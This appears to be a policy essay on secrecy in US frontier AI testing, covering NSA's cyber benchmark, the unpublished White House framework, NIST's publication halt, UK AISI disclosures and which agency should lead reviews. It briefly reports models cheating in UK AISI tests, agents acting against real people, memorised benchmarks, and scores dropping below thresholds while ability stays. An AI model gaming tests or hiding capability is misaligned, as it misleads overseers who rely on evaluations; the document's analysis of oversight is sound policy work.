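Suppose NSA spends 20 days running a model against a copy of a military network, and the model gets in through an unrepaired flaw. NSA could safely tell the public which model it tested, how long the test lasted, how many attempts were made, and that it asked the developer for a stronger safeguard. It would have to keep the task secret because the task would reveal the flaw, and probably the score too, because that would show how weak the network is.

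There is a strong case for keeping test tasks secret even when they contain no intelligence, because models can memorize public ones. That may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the public test ExploitBench. But secret tasks can still be badly designed. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way (the story was reprinted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). A flaw like that could last for years if only the test's designers read the transcripts.

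Withholding a score doesn't stop people from talking about it. After the secret trial of Mythos, the public had to choose between Senator Warner's alarming claim and an anonymous official's much milder account. A two-sentence official summary would have been more accurate than Warner's claim and more credible than the anonymous account.

### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409 makes the cyber benchmark secret, and its text in the Federal Register doesn't require anyone to publish results or report them to Congress. The order doesn't classify the voluntary framework for early access. Policymakers and other observers therefore expected to read it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

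Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework before officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to release it. American allies were also left out, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A small developer can't tell whether the framework, which its largest rivals helped to shape, will cover its next model.

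CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's submission of Astra is publicly known only because Sam Altman chose to mention it.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it decides when to limit access to a model. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, which the US government can't switch off, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

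In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which also included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen. The organisations accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law on the same subject.

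Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes the arrangement but acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide tasks and some scores, but not the rules on trade secrets or the length of a review. The list of trusted partners is a harder case because every organisation on it holds a model that spies would like to steal. The government could still publish the criteria for joining without the names.

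The strongest attempt to get the framework released has been a lawsuit by the nonprofit group Protect Democracy. On 7 August the group asked the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the complete text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). By 1 September it had sued. Its *Complaint* (2026) names that bureau, the Treasury and two White House offices, but not NSA. The group also wants the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the contracts, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

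The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Act exempts trade secrets and internal deliberations as well as classified material, so a court could let the government withhold parts of an unclassified framework. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the government had published the framework.

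### The halt at the NIST centre

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the NIST centre "has stopped publishing its research", but the halt began months earlier. In the second week of June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to the Journal's article, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May, the White House had also told the centre to take down its announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The announcement was the most harmless item in the table, and the news had already spread.

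In at least one exception to the halt, the centre and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. Nobody in government has explained why. Officials may have cared mainly about American models, or the British partner may have made a difference. According to La Nación, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The deadline for the framework passed that month, so if officials meant the halt to last only while they carried out the order, they let it continue past the deadline.

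The centre still does useful public research, but the public has lost most of what it used to learn about particular models. In October NIST, NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on AI agents, and in November the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift. Guidance explains how to run a test but doesn't report the results, as an assessment would. The November draft explains how to design a good uplift trial, but not whether any current model gives a novice dangerous help.

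The public never had a right to that information. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. The centre published by choice, so officials could simply instruct it to stop. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, apparently far more than it had published, so the public was already seeing only a selection.

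### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI publishes much more. Its reports on Mythos Preview describe the method, the results and the limits of the simulated networks, so outsiders can judge how far to trust the results. It has also reported problems in its own testing, including how often models cheated and an evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people. An agency that cared only about its reputation would have withheld these failures, which other testers can learn from.

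The institute also withholds a good deal. In February 2024 it said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive information. That May, it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. It now names models routinely but mostly describes its cyber tasks in general terms, such as their number and the experience a person would need to solve them.

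The British record is weakest on disclosure after a test. UK AISI sends its findings to the developer in private, and the public usually learns about them, if at all, from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre at NIST. The NIST centre may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed private.

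UK AISI also chooses what to publish. If it reports on 10 models, readers can't tell whether it tested 10 or 30, or whether it left out the results that would most embarrass a developer whose cooperation it needs. Still, it has published cyber scores for the most capable models in the world, by name, without releasing the test tasks. This counters the claim that a government can't publish such scores without helping attackers.

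### Whether developers would stop just below a public threshold

A common argument for keeping a threshold secret is that developers would build models to fall just under a public one. Something similar happened with export controls after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded published limits on computing performance and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then sold a version of its A100 chip with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which kept it outside the rules until officials closed the gap a year later.

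The European Union's public threshold for AI models has the same weakness. The model in the earlier example, with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, was just over the limit of 10²⁵ operations. With 8 trillion tokens the total would be:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

The developer would be under the limit with a model that was probably almost as capable. De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that other kinds of further training can also change what a model can do without adding much computing. She therefore wants officials to use training compute as a screen to decide which models to examine. The Commission has a partial remedy because it can designate a model below its limit.

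A threshold for hacking ability is harder to cheat in this way. A developer that makes its model worse at breaking into networks in order to stay below the line has done what the government wanted. The danger is that the score falls but the ability doesn't, which could happen by chance if the test is small. Suppose a model is covered if it finishes a simulated network in at least 3 of 10 attempts, and its true completion rate is 40%. It would fall below the threshold about 17% of the time. A developer that privately tested three nearly identical versions would have a 42% chance of finding at least one below the threshold, which it could then submit with its score.

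Hiding the threshold would make it harder for a developer to choose a version that scores below it, but running more attempts would help more. If the threshold were 30 finishes in 100 attempts, the same model would score below it only about 1.5% of the time, and a developer with three versions would get at least one below it about 4% of the time. The government could also run the final test itself, on tasks the developer had never seen.

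Large developers may work out a secret threshold from their models' results. Suppose NSA tells a company that a model scoring 20 wasn't covered and that one scoring 60 was. The threshold lies between those scores, and each later model that scores in the middle of the remaining range halves that range. After three such models, the company would know the threshold to within 5 points. A small developer with one model would know almost nothing about it. NSA could protect the threshold by withholding scores, but then developers would have trouble fixing whatever it found.

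Publishing the threshold but keeping the tasks secret seems better than publishing both or neither. De Mooy recommends something close to this and points out that encryption export rules long used published key lengths while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The threshold could be a sentence, such as "can take over a small company's network without human help". A foreign spy would learn little from that, and a developer could predict during training whether a review was likely.

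### What a secret pass is worth

Opponents of secrecy sometimes claim that a pass on a secret test tells the public nothing. That is nearly right for people who have no other reason to trust the tester. Suppose one in five new models is dangerous, and a test passes 90% of the safe models and 30% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

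The pass would cut the risk from 20% to about 8%. But a test that passed everything would leave the risk at 20%, and the public can't tell which kind of test NSA runs. NSA's staff know its record, and a bank that has worked with the agency for years may reasonably trust it, but a hospital in another country has little evidence to judge it by. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust NSA to certify AI systems for them.

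Completing the American review doesn't mean a model has passed, because a developer can still release a covered model, and a model that isn't covered may be dangerous in biology. De Mooy suggests letting companies announce that a model has completed the 30-day review, as a reward for taking part. Customers could easily mistake that for approval. The announcement would be less misleading if companies had to state what the agency tested for and whether they changed anything as a result.

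If the agency always disclosed that it had tested a model, that fact alone would be useful. Companies would find it harder to publicize good results and hide bad ones, because readers would notice when a company said nothing about a model they knew the government had tested.

### Ways to publish part of the result

An agency could publish a full assessment after a delay. Open-weight models have been catching up within months, so a score that would guide attackers on launch day is much less useful to them half a year later. Security researchers already delay publishing the details of software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw first. The agency has to fix the publication date in advance, or the delay can become an open-ended halt like the one at the NIST centre since June. Some tasks should stay secret for longer so that testers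 can reuse them.

An agency could also publish a conclusion without the evidence, as the joint American statement on AI and cryptography did in December. Readers had to take its reassurance on trust, although they could compare it with Anthropic's papers.

Yearly statistics are easier to check. De Mooy proposes that the government publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and that it give prompt notice and a reason whenever it restricts a model. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay. The test in the example above would pass about 78% of models, so it would pass 20 in a row less than 1% of the time. If an agency claimed that accuracy but reported such a run, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim or the assumption about how many models are dangerous. The figures need to be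 complete, but the government's report on software flaws left out how many it had kept secret. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers may also guess which model a figure refers to.

Reviewers from outside the agency could read the secret material and say publicly whether the tests were sound. Britain's IPCO inspectors already do this for decisions about software flaws. A reviewer with a security clearance could check whether NSA had run enough attempts, read a sample of transcripts and compared the model with tools that attackers already had. The agency usually controls who gets a clearance and what those people see, so the reviewer would need a legal right to the files.

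The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September also provides for outside checks. The companies promised independent auditors and board committees to review the audits, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). They also agreed to admit outside experts who could blow the whistle, according to Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). These people would examine the developers, but they would not see whether NSA had set a sensible threshold or applied it fairly.

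Congress can receive classified information that the public can't, and its intelligence committees already oversee NSA. But Congress relies on agencies being willing to brief it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), concerned the department in general rather than the testing centre. As a member of the minority, she couldn't issue a subpoena alone. Disclosure would depend less on which party ran the committee if a law required a yearly report with an unclassified part.

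NSA and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files and publish unclassified findings. De Mooy would require a reviewing agency that missed its reporting deadlines to notify Congress or an inspector general. Inspectors general are well suited to checking whether testers deleted a model on time or passed its secrets to hackers, but less suited to judging the quality of a cyber test. Their independence also has limits, as Trump showed when he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

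Without any new law, a developer can use its system card to name the government bodies that tested its model, say which version they had and for how long, and list what they found and what the developer fixed. But the developer writes the card and can leave out or soften an awkward finding. The testing agreement could let the agency add a short unclassified statement in its own words. If the developer refused to print it, the agency could publish the statement itself.

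## Which agency should lead

A testing agency that publishes its own statement about a model has to be both competent and credible to readers. No American agency fully meets both conditions today, and people who disagree about which one should lead often have different priorities.

Most of the argument about which agency should lead concerns seven criteria. The agency needs people with the technical skill to run a test properly and spot a misleading score. It needs access to secrets, such as how military networks detect intruders. It should be independent of everyone who stands to gain from the result, including developers, politicians and its own government's hackers. Developers must trust it with unreleased models, and the public must have some way to hold it to account. It also needs enough staff and money to test every important model in time, and some power to act if a developer ignores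 a warning.

These criteria often conflict. An agency with more power to act may find developers less willing to volunteer their models, and one that holds more secrets can usually show the public less. A lack of independence is harder to fix than a lack of expertise, classified information or money, because an agency can get the first two from elsewhere in government and the third from Congress.

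### NSA

NSA already leads on cyber, because the June order lets its director decide which models count as covered. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times described the order as a win for the National Cyber Director and the Treasury secretary, who wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials were annoyed, because they thought the NIST centre was already doing the work.

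The case for NSA rests on its hackers, its classified networks and its intelligence about foreign groups. It can also afford the staff and computing power. NSA has some leverage over developers, too, though the order doesn't state it. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication about national security law, voluntary cooperation is less voluntary when the federal government is your customer. A developer that hopes for Pentagon contracts will be reluctant to ignore NSA's advice.

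Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column defending the secret framework, adds that early access gives the government a head start in both offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This head start is a real national advantage, but it is also what worries opponents of a dual mandate.

NSA does worst on public accountability. Hickok compares the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria, takes public comments, or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. A developer that thinks NSA has misjudged its model has no comparable way to contest the assessment.

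### The NIST centre

OpenAI has campaigned hardest for the NIST centre. Its proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, and would make the centre the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". On 3 August, as officials finished the testing framework, the company said it had asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists the central role in any cyber testing. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to China's more centralised strategy.

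OpenAI's reasons are mostly practical. The centre already has relationships with the leading developers and can run sophisticated tests. Its May agreements also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST, so a civilian lead could still use secret evidence. But OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* accepts that the centre isn't ready and says it first needs permanent authorisation and funding, and more freedom in hiring.

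Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, supports the idea for another reason. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes him as saying that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is "the way to ensure it does not become a licensing regime". Developers can dispute a test they can see, and it's harder for officials to use such a test to quietly block a model.

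That restraint has a drawback. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, objects that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's deployment. If the centre found that a model would help novices make a virus, the developer could still release it. OpenAI is also recommending who should evaluate its own models, so its preference for an evaluator without a veto is unsurprising. Its argument could still be right, but its support is better evidence that developers trust the centre than that the public should.

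### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to assess frontier models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme there within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include the weights. Those who released such a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

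The bill would therefore give the tester far more power than the NIST centre or NSA has under the voluntary scheme. But it would require developers only to take part and supply information, not to get a good result. If a developer cooperated fully and the results were alarming, the department would still need further legislation to stop the developer.

The Energy Department has biologists, nuclear specialists, classified computers and long experience of handling dangerous secrets. It can help assess cyber risk too, because its Idaho laboratory studies how attackers could damage power equipment. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the NIST centre to the Energy, War or State departments. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has a similar problem, since it has a supercomputing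 agreement with AI companies and may not want to upset them.

The threshold is also crude. The model in the European example, with 200 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need more than eight times as much training computation to reach 10²⁶ operations. A smaller model that specialised in biology could easily fall below the threshold.

### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed a different remedy in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. Liu accepts the aims of the June order but objects to two of its features.

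The order lets NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, the person best placed to notice is the one who approved it, and outside experts can't catch the mistake. The director must consult other officials, but that doesn't mean they can check the tests. The order also sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether a company deserved its place or why another was refused.

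Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-run institutions that depend on federal support. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already work on AI and cybersecurity, and the rules on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money.

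The assessor would examine the model and pass its findings to the federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor checks their security.

A second tester could catch many mistakes. Suppose that 20 models arrive in a year and 4 are dangerous. As in the earlier example, one test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it would miss 1.2 dangerous models and flag 1.6 safe ones. If a second test had the same error rates, its errors were independent, and a flag from either test were enough, the figures would be:

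dangerous models missed = 4 × 0.3² = 0.36

safe models flagged = 16 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 3.0

Most of the missed models would be identified, but nearly twice as many safe ones would face extra scrutiny. An assessor that used NSA's tasks and threshold would catch mistakes in running the test but not a badly chosen task, which would mislead both testers in the same way. The assessor has to write some of its own tasks to get the full benefit of an independent assessment.

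Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That seems reasonable if the assessor works alongside NSA. But if the assessor takes 25 days to prepare, test and report, and NSA then repeats the tests for 10 days, the 35-day review would exceed the order's 30-day limit. Developers would also have to trust more people with an unreleased model.

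Funding is a bigger difficulty. An assessor that takes no money from developers can still depend on NSA. The Defense Department, which includes NSA, would choose the assessors and already sponsors all four. NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. Sponsors normally review these arrangements at least every five years, so a centre that publicly contradicted NSA might worry about renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service, FFRDCs must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports them, which is supposed to help them give objective advice. It may do so on an engineering question where the sponsor wants the right answer, but it is less reassuring when the question is whether the sponsor got something wrong.

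Choosing different sponsors would reduce the problem. NIST has its own FFRDC for cybersecurity, also run by MITRE, and 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs. The Department of Homeland Security's biodefence centre, NBACC, is also an FFRDC. Liu's method could therefore work without making NSA's parent department responsible for checking NSA.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It objects that safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies select. Government funding would solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide which agency controls the money.

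### Criteria for trusted partners

Liu's second proposed remedy is for NIST to publish criteria based on what a trusted partner does, in consultation with the directors of NSA and CISA. Companies could then judge their chances before applying, and refused applicants would have a basis for appeal.

The Federation's idea could work by requiring an applicant to show that it runs critical infrastructure, or maintains software on which many operators depend, and that it has people who can repair the flaws a model finds. The applicant would also have to control who used the model, keep logs, disclose its owners and report flaws in other companies' products to their makers. A 40-employee supplier whose software controls the pumps at 300 water companies would qualify if it met the security conditions, but a famous bank that wanted to try the model on its marketing would not.

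NSA would still need a way to exclude an applicant on secret evidence, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service had penetrated the applicant. NSA could give that evidence to a cleared reviewer outside the agency and tell the applicant which criterion it had failed. Spies could use published criteria to make a front company look suitable, but they could already guess most of those criteria.

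| Criterion | NSA | NIST centre | Energy Department | Defence-funded research centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Excellent in cyber, little in biology | Strong in measurement, borrows other specialists | Strong in biology and nuclear, some cyber | Strong in cyber, varied in biology |
| Access to secrets | Best on networks and adversaries | Mostly through other agencies | Best on nuclear weapons, good on biology | Through their sponsors |
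| Independence | Its hackers may gain by the result | Exposed to political pressure and Commerce's interest in growth | Works with AI companies | Free of developers' money but not of the Pentagon's |
| Developers' trust | Mixed after June 2026 | Good among the largest developers | Good in Anthropic's nuclear work, otherwise little tested | Little tested |
| Public accountability | Weak | Better, until it had to stop publishing | Mixed, because much of its work is secret | Depends on the sponsor |
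| Staff and money | Ample | Very limited | Ample | Adequate if the sponsor pays |
| Power to act | Designates models and is a customer | Advice only | Advice now, compulsory testing under the bill | Advice only |

### Where the legislation stands

Most of the bills would strengthen the Commerce Department's role, not NSA's.

| Measure | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make evaluation by the Energy Department compulsory | Introduced in September 2025, with the Senate Commerce Committee |
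| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put the NIST centre into law, authorise $20 million and study moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee considered amendments in late June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million for the centre, move it within Commerce and have it license auditors | Discussion draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make Commerce tell congressional leaders about reports of serious AI incidents | Proposed bill |

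The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal and probably the easiest to pass. According to Transformer, some members wanted to give the centre more money, but a House rule capped what the bill could authorise at $20 million. The bill would only permit that spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Establishing the centre in law could matter more than the money, because a later commerce secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo.

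The more ambitious Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted it. Most Democrats objected to its provision overriding some state AI laws, and the sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses itself, but did not assign responsibility for testing models before public release. Members of Congress often attach technology measures to the yearly defence act because it nearly always passes, so a provision on the NIST centre could reach the president that way. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

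### How weak the NIST centre is

Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, rather than the Associated Press's $10 million, because it included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much, or nearly $90 million, which is close to the roughly $80 million that the Associated Press's comparison implies. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so its funding per person is somewhat less than twice the centre's. The extra money can pay for computing and laboratory trials.

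Transformer credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. But the centre lacks influence. It apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June directive, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision.

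The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April, four days into the job. The Journal reported that some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

The evidence for informal reporting to the White House is weaker, because it comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. In any case, closeness to a head of government doesn't prove interference. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and Transformer treats such links as a source of influence. But UK AISI still publishes results, while American officials told the NIST centre to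 stop publishing them.

The United States can't simply rely on the better-funded British institute. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let American officials review new models before UK AISI tested them. An American review that covered only hacking could therefore delay the more thorough British work on biology.

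### Political pressure or an offensive mission

A civilian tester under political pressure might soften a finding about a company the president likes, or exaggerate one about a company he doesn't. An agency with an offensive mission might withhold a finding that its hackers could use. There is no public proof that either has happened in a model review. But the White House has visibly interfered with the NIST centre's leadership and publications, whereas the worry about NSA rests mostly on its motives and on older cases such as Dual_EC_DRBG.

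On that evidence, political pressure looks like the more immediate danger. It could affect the review of any model, including one with no value to hackers. The centre is also so small that losing a director and a few researchers could disable it, while NSA has thousands of experts and would keep functioning after similar losses.

NSA isn't protected from political pressure, however. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation. The president can also dismiss the director who decides whether a model is covered. Moving a test from NIST to NSA would therefore give it to an agency with an offensive mission without removing the political pressure.

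Giving NSA the lead would also make interference harder to detect. People learned of the pressure on the NIST centre because former officials talked to reporters and because an agency that used to publish suddenly stopped. An NSA employee who disclosed that a classified test had been distorted could go to prison, and NSA had no series of public reports whose interruption people would notice.

Congress could also do more about political pressure. It could give the centre's director a fixed term, require a reason for any dismissal and make the centre publish an unclassified summary of each test. Courts might not uphold a limit on the president's power to dismiss the director, but the duty to publish would remain. An inspector could watch how NSA handles findings, but no rule can remove the agency's interest in foreign networks while spying on them is its job. Political pressure on a legally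 protected centre is therefore a smaller danger than NSA's conflict of interest. That is much less certain for the centre as it was in late 2026, with an acting head and no permission to publish.

### A model strong only in cyber

NSA would be a capable lead for assessing a model that regularly takes over simulated company networks but provides no more biological information than a textbook. It could test the model against monitored networks and identify which foreign groups would benefit. It would also write the threshold, decide whether the model crossed it and possibly use what it learned.

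If the NIST centre led, it could run the simulated networks and report the model's abilities with proper error margins. It would need NSA to judge the model's chances against defended military systems, and CISA to do the same for hospitals and water companies. The Energy Department would also need help from NSA and CISA, although it could test attacks on power equipment itself. The Software Engineering Institute would be the best suited of the Federation's four centres to lead, because it has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws for decades.

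All four agencies could manage this case, so the choice depends mainly on which one should judge the result. NSA has the clearest conflict of interest in that role.

### A model strong only in biology

If a model can guide a novice through difficult virus work but fails every hacking test, the June order wouldn't cover it. NSA would have nothing to decide, and the NIST centre could test the model but would have no government threshold to apply.

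The Energy Department looks much better here, though it would still need help from the health agencies. NBACC would be a more natural assessor than the Federation, because three of the Federation's four centres specialise in engineering, computing or software.

Biological trials also take longer than cyber tests. A cyber tester can finish dozens of automated attempts in a month, but the 2025 laboratory trial gave novices eight weeks. A biological tester with 30 days would have to rely on question sets and expert reviewers, or begin a trial months earlier on an unfinished version of the model. Using NSA's process for all risks would probably lead to rushed biological tests.

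### Setting, running and judging the test

With a single lead agency, a developer would send its model to one place, officials couldn't blame each other for a missed danger, and a decision might take days instead of weeks. The two cases suggest that this agency should coordinate the work but not do all of it.

| Role | Strong in cyber | Strong in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Set the test | NIST centre and CISA publish the threshold, and NSA adds secret tasks | NIST centre, health agencies and the Energy Department |
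| Run it | NIST centre, with NSA on classified networks | NIST centre, with national laboratories or NBACC |
| Judge the result | Interagency board | The same board, with biologists advising |

The NIST centre would be the developer's contact in both cases, and it could bring in an outside assessor when a result was close. The centre would need more staff and money than it has now to do this. Setting the tests in advance would not lengthen the review period. De Mooy wants an unclassified statement of the kinds of ability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the decision process. This would let outsiders see whether the judge had followed the rules.

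Agencies that write or run a test should not judge its results. A small board could do so instead, with members from the Commerce, Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and Health departments, and NSA could give evidence through the Defense Department. Members who had helped to write or run a test could answer questions about it but not vote. NSA might reasonably object to being overruled by people who understand the evidence less well. Requiring the board to give written reasons when it rejected a tester's advice would help, and a classified version could go to Congress.

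The Super Intelligence Force already brings several agencies together, so the president might give it this role. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has said its report will recommend what the federal government should do about AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), so it would face political pressure. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which would give the Force an interest in spying.

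A board could also be slow, particularly if its members disagreed. In a 30-day review, the testers might get 25 days and the board the last 5. If the board missed the deadline, the testers' recommendation could stand until it voted, so a member couldn't delay a model by refusing to meet.
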